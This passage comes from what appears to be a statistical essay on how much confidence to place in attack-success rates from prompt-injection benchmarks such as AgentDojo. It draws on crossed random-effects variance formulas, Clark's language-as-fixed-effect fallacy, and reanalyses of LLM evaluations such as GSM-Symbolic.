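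Both studies concern rankings, where an effect that shifts every system equally cancels out. In an attack success rate for a single agent, the user-task and injection-task effects don't cancel, so both contribute fully to its variance. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate learners' English, makes the same distinction. Its error variance for absolute scores includes extra terms for prompts and models that are uniformly strict or lenient.

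Kishore also uses simulated ratings to compare ways to allocate a budget. Five runs with one prompt and one model raised reliability from 0.74 to 0.78, while four ratings from two prompts crossed with two models gave 0.88. Because the data are simulated, these numbers show how the formula behaves but are not evidence about real raters.

### Combining AgentDojo's four suites

AgentDojo's overall score is an average over four separate grids. Treating the suites as fixed strata means that the claim covers these four settings and no others, so differences between suites add no uncertainty. The tasks in one suite are independent of those in another. If suite $s$ has $n_s$ of the $n$ rows, its weight in the overall score is $n_s/n$, and

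$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y) = \sum_s \left(\frac{n_s}{n}\right)^2 \mathrm{Var}(\bar y_s)$$

The grids below come from Debenedetti and colleagues. The effective sizes, intervals and variance shares are illustrative calculations that use the same assumed shares, a 50% success rate in every suite, and one run per pair.

| Suite | Grid | Rows | Effective sample size | 95% interval | Share of the overall variance |
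|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40×6 | 240 | 18.2 | ±23.0 points | 54% |
| Slack | 21×5 | 105 | 14.2 | ±26.0 points | 13% |
| Travel | 20×7 | 140 | 19.2 | ±22.4 points | 17% |
| Banking | 16×9 | 144 | 22.9 | ±20.5 points | 15% |
| All four, weighted by rows | | 629 | 67 | ±12 points | 100% |

The naive interval for 629 rows is ±3.9 points, about a third as wide as the interval that accounts for the crossed design. Banking has only 144 rows but the highest effective size of the four suites, because it has the most injection tasks. Workspace has a lower effective size, but its 240 rows give it 38% of the overall score. This mismatch between weight and effective size explains why the overall effective size is 67, less than the suites' total of 74.

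With the 14 injection tasks in version 1.2.1, the workspace suite's effective size rises from 18 to 40 under the same assumptions. The benchmark grows from 629 rows to 949, but its effective size rises only from 67 to about 85, which gives an interval of ±10.6 points. The new attacks made the workspace score more precise and increased its weight in the overall score, while the other three suites stayed the same.

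### How the answer depends on the shares

All of these illustrations depend heavily on the assumed 30% for injection tasks. Estimates from real evaluations may be higher or lower, and may differ between agents. For the 40×6 suite at a success rate of 50%, with one run per pair, other shares would give these results:

| User tasks | Injection tasks | Interaction and run noise | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% interval |
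|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 60% | 13.2 | 18 | ±23.0 points |
| 0% | 5% | 95% | 2.95 | 81 | ±10.9 points |
| 10% | 0% | 90% | 1.5 | 160 | ±7.7 points |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 | 240 | ±6.3 points |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 40 | 6 | ±40.0 points |

If all injection tasks are equally effective on average, the naive interval is nearly right. User tasks alone widen it by about 22%, since each occurs in six rows. But an injection-task share of 2.6% would double the variance of the score, because each injection task occurs in 40 rows.

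At the other extreme, injection tasks account for all the variance. Each attack then either always works or never works, whatever the user task, so its 40 rows are copies and the effective sample size equals the number of injection tasks. The password attack that Alizadeh and colleagues tested in the banking suite behaved this way on most models, failing with all 16 user tasks.

With six injection tasks, the effective size is at least six. An evaluator can always choose six of the 240 rows so that no two share a user task or an injection task. Hounyo and colleagues call such a selection a matching, and show that its rows are independent and that the average over the whole table has a variance no larger than the average over one matching.

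Tasks can still matter a great deal even when there is no user-task or injection-task variance. Suppose half of all user requests are in English and half in Spanish, the same is true of injections, and an attack succeeds exactly when the two languages match. Every injection task then succeeds with half of all possible user tasks, and every user task is vulnerable to half of all possible injections. Both main effects are therefore zero, all the variance is interaction, and the effective size is 240.

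The rows can be uncorrelated and still be dependent. If all six injections happen to be in English, the score is the share of user tasks in English. If three are in English and three in Spanish, the score is 50%, whichever user tasks are in the suite. The variance formula correctly averages the spread over these possibilities, but the distribution of scores has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal curve. Menzel analyzes a similar model, in which each outcome is the product of a row effect and a column effect, and shows that the average doesn't approach a normal distribution even in a large table. An interval of ±1.96 standard errors can therefore cover the true value more or less than 95% of the time, even when the variance is right.

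Pure interaction also requires an exact balance between the two languages. If 60% of user requests were in English, English injections would succeed 60% of the time and Spanish ones 40%. Injection tasks would then account for 4% of the variance, which gives a design effect of 2.56 and reduces the effective sample size from 240 to 94.

### Grids with gaps

The formula so far applies to complete grids. In an incomplete grid such as INFUSE's, some injection tasks can occur more often than others. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, proved a version that covers this case. For a table with $N$ rows and one run per pair,

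$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{\nu_A\,\sigma^2_A + \nu_B\,\sigma^2_B + \sigma^2_{AB} + \sigma^2_e}{N}, \qquad \nu_B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j n_j^2$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of rows with injection task $j$, and $\nu_B$ is the average, over all rows, of the number of rows with the same injection task, counting the row itself. $\nu_A$ is the same average for user tasks. In a complete grid, $\nu_A = J$ and $\nu_B = I$, which gives the earlier formula.

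Unequal counts always increase the variance from injection tasks. Suppose six injection tasks occur in 90, 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 of 240 rows. Then $\nu_B$ is 56.7, compared with 40 for equal counts, and the six tasks contribute as much variance as 4.2 equally frequent tasks would.

Owen's main example was a set of about 100 million movie ratings from Netflix. For the average rating, about 646 ratings came from the same customer and about 56,200 were of the same movie. A calculation that treats ratings as independent understates the variance from customers and from movies by roughly these factors. Gao and Owen (2016), in *Efficient moment calculations for variance components in large unbalanced crossed random effects*, express this as an effective sample size. There were about 18,000 movies, so for statistics that depend mainly on movies, the 100 million ratings might be equivalent to about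 18,000 observations. Because a few popular movies received a large share of the ratings, the effective size could be closer to 2,000.

### Shares of probability and shares of log-odds

The variance components in these formulas describe differences in the probability of success. Statistical models for yes-or-no outcomes usually work with the log-odds instead, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where effects can add up without pushing a probability below 0 or above 1. In such a model, the run noise has a fixed variance of $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.29. If only injection tasks differ, with a variance of $\tau^2$ on this scale, their share is

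$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \pi^2/3}$$

Martin and colleagues warn against using this share to calculate a design effect, because the share describes an unobserved continuous quantity behind the outcomes, while the design effect requires the correlation between the observed zeros and ones.

The two shares can differ a lot. Suppose the log-odds of success are normally distributed across injection tasks with a standard deviation of 2. The log-odds share is then 55% at any success rate. The share on the probability scale, calculated numerically, is 39% if the average success rate is 50% and 25% if it is about 7%. With six injection tasks, the ceiling on the effective sample size is therefore 15 in the first case and 24 in the second. Using the log-odds share would wrongly give 11 in both cases.

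Even on the log-odds scale, the share depends on how the noise variance is defined. Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth (2017), in *The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient*, describe a second definition, which gives a variance of 4 at a success rate of 50% and more at other rates. In the example above, this definition would lower the share at a 50% success rate from 55% to 50%.

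The choice of scale also affects what counts as an interaction. Suppose an injection task adds 2 to the log-odds of success for each of two user tasks. If the success rate was 50% for one and 2% for the other, it rises to 88% and 13%. A model with no interaction in the log-odds can therefore have a sizable interaction in the probabilities.

Hardy and colleagues report their variance components on the log-odds scale, so they can't go directly into the formula for effective sample size. An evaluator with a log-odds model first has to convert the model's predictions into probabilities and calculate the components from those. The conversion depends on the success rate, so variance shares calculated for an undefended agent may not apply to the same agent with a defense that stops most attacks.

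## The stimulus-sampling critique from psycholinguistics

The variance formula for a crossed design treats user tasks and injection tasks as samples from larger populations. In the 1960s and 1970s, psycholinguists, who study how people process language, argued over whether to treat words as samples too. Many of their experiments were crossed like an agent benchmark. Every participant read every word on a list, so one unusually easy word could raise everyone's results.

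### Two experimenters with different word lists

The psychologist Edmund Coleman raised the problem in 1964, and Herbert Clark made it famous in 1973 with *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. Clark illustrated it with a thought experiment of Coleman's, which Ball, Chen and Herley retell in *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024). Two experimenters test whether people perform some task, such as spelling or typing, better with nouns or with verbs, when English nouns and verbs are in fact equally easy on average. The first experimenter draws some nouns and verbs at random, tests a group of people on them, and finds a statistically significant advantage for nouns. The second draws different words and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Both calculated their results correctly, and each would probably get the same result by testing new people on the same words.

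Some invented numbers show how easily this can happen. Suppose the task is to recognize words as quickly as possible, and the average time a word takes varies from word to word with a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds (ms). Each experimenter draws 20 nouns and 20 verbs. The gap between the two lists' averages then has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{30^2}{20}+\frac{30^2}{20}} \approx 9.5 \text{ ms}$$

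even though nouns and verbs as a whole do not differ. With 40 participants, suppose the standard error calculated from differences between participants is 5 ms. An experimenter who uses only this standard error will find a "significant" difference about 36% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Recruiting 160 participants halves the standard error to 2.5 ms, and the false-positive rate rises to about 62%. Extra participants measure the gap between these particular lists more precisely, and that gap is almost never exactly zero. With 160 participants each, about one pair of experimenters in five would reach significant results in opposite directions.

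### The premises of the argument

Clark's argument can be set out in steps:

1. The researcher wants to draw a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general.
2. The words in the experiment are a small selection, and another researcher would have chosen others.
3. Words of the same class differ in difficulty.
4. The average difficulty of a list therefore differs somewhat from the average of its class, and everyone who reads the list is affected by the same deviation.
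5. A test based only on differences between participants cannot detect a deviation that all of them share.
6. A significant result on that test therefore supports a conclusion about other people reading the same words, but not about other words.

The researcher has analyzed words as a fixed effect but drawn a conclusion that requires treating them as a random effect. A researcher who cares only about these 40 words can treat them as fixed. Otherwise, how much the mismatch matters depends on how much words vary.

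Clark showed that treating words as a random effect could change published conclusions. An experiment from 1970 had found that people recognize words with several meanings faster than words with one. When Clark reanalyzed the data with both participants and words as random effects, this advantage was no longer significant, but the effect of word frequency remained. Clark said that "almost everyone" in language research made the mistake, as quoted in the Dutch journal *Tijdschrift voor Taalbeheersing* (volume 27).

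### F1, F2 and min F′

Clark's remedy starts from two tests. The by-subjects test, which gives a statistic called $F_1$, averages over words so that each participant has one mean for nouns and one for verbs, then compares the noun-verb difference with its variation across participants. The by-items test, which gives $F_2$, averages over participants so that each word has one mean, then compares the noun-verb difference with the variation across words.

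For two conditions, each $F$ is the squared difference divided by a squared standard error. If $D$ is the observed difference, $V_1$ the squared standard error across participants and $V_2$ the squared standard error across words, then

$$F_1 = \frac{D^2}{V_1}, \qquad F_2 = \frac{D^2}{V_2}$$

Neither test alone supports a conclusion about both new people and new words. Clark combined them into

$$\min F' = \frac{F_1 F_2}{F_1+F_2} = \frac{D^2}{V_1+V_2}$$

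The second form shows why this works: the two sources of uncertainty are added before the difference is compared with them.

Suppose that in the invented experiment with 40 participants, nouns are 21 ms faster than verbs. The standard error is 5 ms across participants and 10 ms across words. (The second is slightly above 9.5 ms because each word's average also contains some noise from individual trials.) Then

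$$F_1 = \left(\frac{21}{5}\right)^2 = 17.64, \qquad F_2 = \left(\frac{21}{10}\right)^2 = 4.41, \qquad \min F' = \frac{17.64\times 4.41}{17.64+4.41} = 3.53$$

To judge whether a value of $F$ is significant, a researcher also needs the degrees of freedom, which reflect how much data went into the standard error. $F_1$ has 39 here and $F_2$ has 38. For min $F'$ they are

$$\frac{(F_1+F_2)^2}{F_1^2/38 + F_2^2/39} \approx 56$$

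At the 5% level, the thresholds are about 4.1 for $F_1$ and $F_2$ and 4.0 for min $F'$. Both separate tests are therefore significant, but the combined test is not (p ≈ 0.07). Many psycholinguists came to report $F_1$ and $F_2$ side by side and to accept an effect if both were significant, which is a more lenient rule than the test Clark proposed.

Min $F'$ is a shortcut for a statistic called quasi-$F$, or $F'$. Trial noise contributes to both $V_1$ and $V_2$, so adding them counts the noise twice. Quasi-$F$ corrects for this by also adding the noise to the numerator, but the researcher needs the full data to estimate the noise. Min $F'$ leaves the noise out of the numerator, so it is never larger than quasi-$F$, and a reader can calculate it from two published numbers. If noise accounts for 10 of the 25 units in $V_1$, quasi-$F$ in the example is $(441+10)/125 = 3.61$, only slightly higher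 than min $F'$.

Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect and counted how often each test gave a false positive. In extreme cases, $F_1$ and $F_2$ gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended. Min $F'$ was usually very close to quasi-$F$, but both were very conservative when words varied little or when participants responded to the treatment in much the same way. Min $F'$ is conservative in these cases because it counts trial noise twice. If all words are equally hard and all participants respond alike, $V_1$ and $V_2$ both consist of the same trial noise, and min $F'$ is half as large as it should be. In a large experiment, a test with an intended false positive rate of 5% would then have a rate of about 0.6%, and it would miss many real effects.

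### Objections about random sampling and matched lists

Edward Wike and James Church objected in 1976 that psycholinguists usually choose words that fit the experiment instead of drawing them at random. Random-effects analysis assumes random draws. Jacob Cohen made a similar point in the same exchange, under the title *Random Means Random*.

The objection is correct about the practice, but it applies equally to participants. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) point out in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items* that psychologists mostly test whoever is available at the local university, but still treat participants as random because they want to learn about language users in general. The paper applies the same reasoning to words and sentences. Speakers can combine words without limit, so the sentences in any experiment have to be a sample.

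This reply shows that the two cases are alike, but it does not make either sample random. If a researcher picks words by hand, a random-effects analysis describes how much results would vary over words chosen in a similar way, but it does not reveal a bias in the choice. Treating the words as fixed does not help someone who wants a general conclusion. It narrows the interval by leaving out the variation between words, although hand-picked words are, if anything, weaker evidence about the language than random ones.

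Another objection concerns how researchers assign words to conditions. Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, argued that many researchers had misunderstood Clark's point and were using the wrong tests. The by-subjects test is biased because the words in the two conditions differ in average difficulty. Researchers can often prevent this by matching the lists, so that each noun has a verb of similar length and frequency, or by counterbalancing, so that every word appears in both conditions for different participants. Counterbalancing is impossible when comparing nouns with verbs, but it works when comparing words read with and without a hint, because each word's difficulty then affects both conditions equally. With careful matching or counterbalancing, Raaijmakers and colleagues considered $F_1$ sufficient. Otherwise they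 recommended min $F'$. They saw no justification in either case for requiring $F_1$ and $F_2$ to be significant separately.

Counterbalancing removes differences in difficulty but not differences in how words respond to the treatment. In *A further look at the "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, Raaijmakers (2003) considers the case where only some words show the effect. Suppose a hint speeds up recognition by 40 ms for half of all words and does nothing for the rest. The average effect is 20 ms, but an experiment that happens to use mostly responsive words will find a larger one. The choice of words therefore still affects the result, even though every word appears in both conditions.

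### Mixed models and the limits of adding participants

Researchers can now estimate all these sources of variation together in a mixed-effects model, which contains both fixed and random effects. Baayen and colleagues explain the method with a small invented data set in which three people respond to three words, each presented after a short and a long delay. The 18 reaction times are sums of known parts. For the first person, first word and short delay, the parts are

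$$522.2 - 19.0 - 26.2 + 11.0 - 28.3 + 15.4 = 475.1 \text{ ms}$$

The average time after a long delay is 522.2 ms, and a short delay reduces it by 19.0 ms. This person is 26.2 ms faster than average but benefits 11.0 ms less from the short delay. The word is an easy one, which reduces the time by 28.3 ms, and the last number is trial noise. Because every word appears with both delays, the 28.3 ms cancels out of the comparison between delays.

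An analyst sees only the reaction times and has to estimate the parts. The model's estimate of the delay effect was −18.9 ms, close to the true value, with a standard error of 8.3 ms. It did less well on the random effects, estimating a perfect negative correlation between a person's overall speed and their response to the delay when the actual correlation was −0.71. Baayen and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had too many parameters for the data and simplified it. Mixed models have advantages over min $F'$: they can handle missing observations and yes-or-no outcomes, and researchers can test whether a random effect of words is needed. But three words are too few to estimate the variation between words well.

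In 2012, Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny applied the argument to social psychology, where participants often react to photographs of people from different groups. They showed that analyses that ignore the sampling of photographs are seriously biased, and recommended mixed models with crossed random effects for participants and stimuli. Two years later, the same three researchers examined statistical power, the probability that an experiment detects a real effect. In a crossed design, as researchers add participants, power typically levels off below 100%, at a maximum that depends on the stimuli and can be low.

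The invented noun and verb experiment has such a limit. If nouns really are 20 ms faster on average, then even with an unlimited number of participants, a valid test would detect the difference only about 54% of the time with 20 words of each class, and about 99% of the time with 80. Six injection tasks similarly limit a suite's effective sample size, however many user tasks the evaluator adds.

Tal Yarkoni broadened the critique in *The Generalizability Crisis*, arguing that psychologists also generalize over tasks, settings and research sites without allowing for variation between them. In one example, a large replication project tested whether describing a criminal's face makes witnesses worse at recognizing it. Many laboratories took part, but all showed participants the same video of a robbery. The project could therefore estimate the effect precisely for that video, but not how much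 the effect would change with another one. According to Ball and colleagues, Yarkoni thinks this kind of mistake underlies many failed replications in the social sciences.

### GPT-4 and the wording of simple questions

Ball and colleagues applied Clark's argument to claims about what language models can do. They gave GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model, simple tasks with definite answers: counting the items in a list, finding its maximum or median, sorting, and multiplying. They generated a new random list for each trial and ran 500 trials in most conditions, about 37,000 in total. GPT-4 has long been superseded, so its scores are only of historical interest, but the experiment shows what a confidence interval can leave out.

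In one task, GPT-4 counted how often "mango" appeared in a list of mangos and peaches. Ball and colleagues then changed details that should not matter to someone who can count. With lists of 20 items, the results were:

| Version of the task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Question first, then the list | 48.2% |
| List first, then the question | 76.2% |
| Question first, "airedale" and "aspidistra" as the items | 29.6% |
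| Question first, mangos 70% of the items on average | 30.8% |

The usual 95% interval for the first result is ±4.4 points. It correctly accounts for the variation between random lists, but swapping the order of the question and the list shifted the score by 28 points. Ball and colleagues conclude that the usual margin of error is a lower bound on the uncertainty about how well the model counts.

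The effects were also hard to predict. With 21 numbers, attaching a person's name to each raised accuracy at finding the median from 36% to 66%, but lowered accuracy at sorting from 88% to 15%. So no single correction for an "easy" or "hard" format could apply to both tasks. In the variance formula, this is an interaction between format and task.

Ball and colleagues show convincingly that wording matters, but their design can't measure how much it matters in general. They compared only two wordings of the counting task. At a list length of 20, the two scores give an interval of 62.2% ± 178 points for the average over all reasonable wordings, which covers every possible score. They suggest generating many rewordings automatically to estimate the variance between them. They also acknowledge that counting and sorting may be unusually hard for language models, so other tasks could be less sensitive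 to wording.

### The GSM-Symbolic dispute

GSM8K is a collection of grade-school math word problems. To build the GSM-Symbolic benchmark, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of these problems into templates and wrote 50 variants of each with different names and numbers. All 25 models they tested tended to do worse on the 5,000 variants than on the 100 originals. They took this as evidence that language models lack genuine reasoning.

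Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the models and analyzed it with Clark's problem in mind. Their mixed model for correct and incorrect answers gives each template its own baseline difficulty, since an original and its 50 variants are versions of one problem. To calculate p-values, they drew 100 templates at random with replacement, refitted the mixed model, and repeated this 2,000 times. Resampling whole templates also allows for the possibility that new names and numbers reduce accuracy more on some problems than on others. Only 8 of the 20 models had a statistically significant change in accuracy.

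Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase in the range of the numbers. When the reanalysis controlled for the size of the numbers, the change in accuracy was no longer significant for four of the eight models. For five of the eight, it was also no longer significant under each of four other prompt formats, which presented the worked examples differently or asked for Python code.

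These results weaken the general conclusion about reasoning, but they do not show that the drop is an illusion. Eight of the 20 models changed significantly in separate tests, with no correction for testing 20 models. If no model had changed, about one would be expected to reach significance by chance. The study may be too small to detect a change in the other twelve. Each template has only one original, however many variants it has, and a score of 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 4 points. Comparing each original with its own variants improves the precision, but a single right or wrong answer is weak evidence of how hard the original is for the model.

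The decline appeared in model after model, but the choice of questions could still explain it, because all the models answered the same ones, just as all the participants in Coleman's thought experiment read the same words. If the 100 originals happen to be easier than their variants, perhaps because their numbers are smaller, most models will do worse on the variants. Adding a 26th model would not guard against this, but using new templates whose originals and variants have numbers of the same size would.

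### One object and ten prompts

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) use the name of the fallacy for a related problem, in which studies run each prompt once and treat the answer as typical. They asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 runs of each. They counted the ideas and used an automatic scorer to rate their originality.

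| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Combination of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The 10.8% is what remains after subtracting the three published shares. Run noise accounts for a third of the variation in one measure and a tenth in the other, so a single run per prompt can mislead. But Clark's concern was the choice of stimuli, and every prompt in the study is about a plastic bottle, so the results can't show whether the same prompts would work equally well for a brick.

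The published intervals are also too narrow to support a general conclusion. For the prompts' share of originality, the 95% interval runs from 35.8% to 37.1%. Haase and colleagues calculated it by resampling the 100 runs of each model-prompt combination while keeping the same 12 models and ten prompts, so it describes how the share would vary if they repeated the study with those models and prompts. For a wider population of prompts, the effective sample size is ten. If prompt effects are normally distributed, a 95% interval for their variance based on ten prompts runs from about half to 3.3 times the estimate.

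### What corresponds to participants and words

An agent safety benchmark resembles a psycholinguistic experiment in most respects, but it has no participants in the usual sense.

| Psycholinguistic experiment | Attack benchmark with one agent |
|---|---|
| Participants | None: all results come from the same agent |
| Words | User tasks and injection tasks |
| Word classes, such as nouns and verbs | Types of attack, such as data theft and direct harm |
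| Repeated trials with the same word | Repeated runs of the same test case |

The analogy works best for the tasks and attacks. Like sentences, they are texts that somebody composed from endless possibilities, and each one appears in many rows. A comparison between types of attack has the same structure as the noun and verb experiment. InjecAgent has 1,054 test cases, but only 32 data theft attacks and 30 direct harm attacks with which to test whether an agent is generally more vulnerable to data theft than to direct harm. No attack belongs to both types, so counterbalancing is impossible.

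A comparison between two defenses, or between two agents, can use the same test cases for both. In this counterbalanced design, the effect of an injection task that works unusually well against everything cancels out of the difference. The effect of an injection task that one defense stops and the other does not remains, as it does in a psycholinguistic experiment when a hint affects people's responses to one word but not to others.

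The by-subjects test cannot be applied to the score of a single agent, however, because ten runs of one agent are repeated trials with one participant. This is not a problem if the evaluator wants to know only about that agent, since there is then no wider population of agents to generalize to. But the evaluator is still in the position of the psychologist with unlimited participants, because more runs do not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks and attacks. Clark's remedy also needs some adaptation, because the two samples in the grid, user tasks and injection tasks, are both samples of stimuli. An evaluator can calculate a standard error across each, but neither measures differences between agents.

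To draw conclusions about language models in general, a study would need a sample of models, and models are less independent of one another than people recruited for an experiment. The 20 models in the GSM-Symbolic reanalysis come from four developers, and nine of the models are versions of Google's Gemma. Models from the same developer are likely to share training data and methods, so they may also share weaknesses.

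People and models can also differ in which stimuli they find hard. In *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs*, Franke, Tsvilodub and Carcassi (2024) tested 302 people on 100 short communication puzzles that had the same logical structure and differed only in details such as colors, shapes and the order of the options. The predictions of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, varied between puzzles in ways that the human answers generally did not. A benchmark designer therefore can't rely on intuition to decide that two wordings of an attack are equivalent.

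Wike and Church's objection to Clark also applies to agent benchmarks, and it is harder to address there because nobody has a list of all the attacks an agent might face, comparable to the dictionary available to a psycholinguist who picks words by hand. Real attackers also choose the attacks they expect to work.

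## Which population of tasks and attacks a score describes

Whether the tasks and attacks in a benchmark count as a sample depends on what the researcher wants to conclude, as it does for the words in an experiment. An attack success rate of 50% on 240 test cases can describe how an agent handles those cases, or how it would handle cases nobody has written yet. These two claims need different uncertainty intervals, even though the score is the same.

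Whether an attack's effect is fixed or random depends on which attacks the score is meant to describe, not on the attack itself. In Kishore's simulated ratings of learners' English, three language models grade each answer with four prompts. The reliability of absolute scores is 0.90 if the three models stand for language models in general, and 0.96 if the claim is only about these three. Kishore considers the higher figure legitimate only for the narrower claim, and wants researchers to state which claim they are making.

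### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) gives the two claims separate names. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those. The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the work in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3.

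The average score estimates both generalized accuracy and benchmark accuracy, but with different errors. Randomness between runs contributes to the error in both estimates. Differences between questions add error only when estimating generalized accuracy, because for benchmark accuracy they are part of what the evaluator wants to measure.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and compared three ways to calculate an interval. The simple average treats each question as one observation. A "regression-free" method also works with averages but uses several runs of each question. The third is a generalized linear mixed model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes with a random effect for each question. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, shows the results for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For benchmark accuracy, the simple average gave much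 wider intervals than necessary. For generalized accuracy, its intervals were valid, but repeated runs made them narrower. The mixed model made them narrower still, but it requires extra assumptions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, another of the benchmarks, show why equal scores can differ in precision. A set of the models averaged about 83% on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered each table problem more consistently across runs, but their accuracy varied more between questions. With the same number of questions and one run each, the intervals for generalized accuracy would be about equally wide. Repeated runs would narrow the interval more for the logic questions, because more of their variance comes from differences between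 runs of the same question.

The simple average gives a valid interval for GPQA-Diamond's wider population because each row is a separate question. In an AgentDojo suite, 40 rows share an injection task, so the same calculation can give an interval that is much too narrow for new attacks. Counting every run as an observation causes a similar error. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) cites a finding by Zhou and colleagues that, for coding tests with repeated runs, the pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones.

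### Four claims from one grid

A crossed benchmark has two lists of items, and each can be treated as fixed or random, so the same data can support four claims. Suppose again that a suite has 40 user tasks and six injection tasks, with one run per pair and a success rate of 50%. Suppose also that user tasks account for 10% of the variance, injection tasks for 30%, their interaction for 30% and run noise for 30%. The intervals based on these assumptions are illustrative.

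| Claim about the agent | Terms in the variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| These 240 cases | $\dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{IJK}$ | ±3.5 points |
| New user tasks, these six attacks | $\dfrac{\sigma^2_A}{I}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{AB}}{IJ}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{IJK}$ | ±6.9 points |
| These 40 user tasks, new attacks | $\dfrac{\sigma^2_B}{J}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{AB}}{IJ}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{IJK}$ | ±22.5 points |
| New user tasks and new attacks | $\dfrac{\sigma^2_A}{I}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_B}{J}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{AB}}{IJ}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{IJK}$ | ±23.0 points |

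When a factor is fixed, its effect becomes part of the quantity being estimated instead of part of the error. In the second claim, the score estimates the average success rate of these six attacks over all user tasks, so if the six are unusually effective, that is part of the average and not an error. The interaction drops out of the error only when both lists are fixed, because a new user task forms new pairs even with an old attack. The two middle rows give the variance for a typical list, but differences between user tasks may be larger or smaller with a particular set of six attacks.

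The naive interval of ±6.3 points is too wide for the first claim and less than a third as wide as it should be for the last two. It is close to the right width for the second, but only because of the assumed shares. To calculate the interval for the first claim, an evaluator needs to run at least some cases twice, because with only one run per case they cannot separate run noise from interaction. Without repeats, they can use the naive interval as a cautious substitute.

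### Finite populations

The items may also come from a larger list that has an end. Cornfield and Tukey (1956), in *Average Values of Mean Squares in Factorials*, developed a model of crossed experiments whose assumptions concern only how the experimenter selects the levels of each factor, and not how the subject of the experiment behaves. It therefore suits agents as well as crops. As Owen notes, the model samples rows and columns without replacement. If an evaluator draws $I$ of $N_A$ user tasks and $J$ of $N_B$ injection tasks in this way, the variance of the score around the average for the full lists is

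$$\left(1-\frac{I}{N_A}\right)\frac{\sigma^2_A}{I}+\left(1-\frac{J}{N_B}\right)\frac{\sigma^2_B}{J}+\left(1-\frac{I}{N_A}\right)\left(1-\frac{J}{N_B}\right)\frac{\sigma^2_{AB}}{IJ}+\frac{\sigma^2_e}{IJK}$$

The expressions in parentheses are finite-population corrections. Each equals 1 when the list is unlimited and 0 when the evaluator tests all of it, so the formula includes the four claims as special cases. The variance components now describe the full lists. For example, if the six attacks are the whole population, the interaction term is zero, but $\sigma^2_A$ measures how much user tasks differ in their average over those six attacks, and that average includes each task's interactions with them.

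Suppose a company lists 12 actions that its agent must never take and turns six of them, picked at random, into injection tasks. With the same variance components as before, the interval for the score on new user tasks and all 12 actions is ±16.8 points, compared with ±23.0 for an unlimited population of attacks. Testing all 12 would reduce the interval to ±5.5 points, or to ±16.6 if the 12 were a sample from an unlimited population.

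Nelder (1977), in *A Reformulation of Linear Models*, calls an effect fixed when the experimenter tests every level in the population, and random when the experimenter tests a random selection of them. He criticized Cornfield and Tukey for equating fixed effects with finite populations and random effects with infinite ones. Under his definition, six actions drawn at random from a list of 12 have random effects even though the list is finite.

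In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) checked finite-population corrections against real results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. Qiu repeatedly drew 40 tasks, five from each of eight repositories, and found that the scores varied slightly less than scores on 40 tasks drawn at random from all 500. The usual design effect predicts the opposite, since tasks from the same repository tend to give similar results. But only ten repositories have at least five tasks, so each draw included eight of the ten eligible repositories. Dropping the corrections from the full formula led to errors of 25% to 35% in the predicted ratio of standard deviations.

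The gain in precision applies only to the 500 tasks. For a thirteenth repository, the corrections would be wrong, and the evaluator would need some other reason to expect similar results. *Two spans of the bridge of inference* (Jessica, 2024), a post on a statistics blog, quotes Cornfield and Tukey's comparison of the path from observations to a conclusion to a bridge that crosses a river by way of an island. Statistics supports the span to the island, and knowledge of the subject has to support the span to the far bank. A geneticist who experiments on one race of fruit fly can draw statistical conclusions only about that race, but will usually, "and often wisely", extend them to the species or to other insects.

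Cornfield and Tukey thought it could be worthwhile to accept a less precise statistical inference if it covered a population closer to the one of interest. For a benchmark designer, this means writing more varied attacks. The differences between injection tasks grow and the interval widens, but less of the conclusion depends on judgment.

### When the test cases are the whole population

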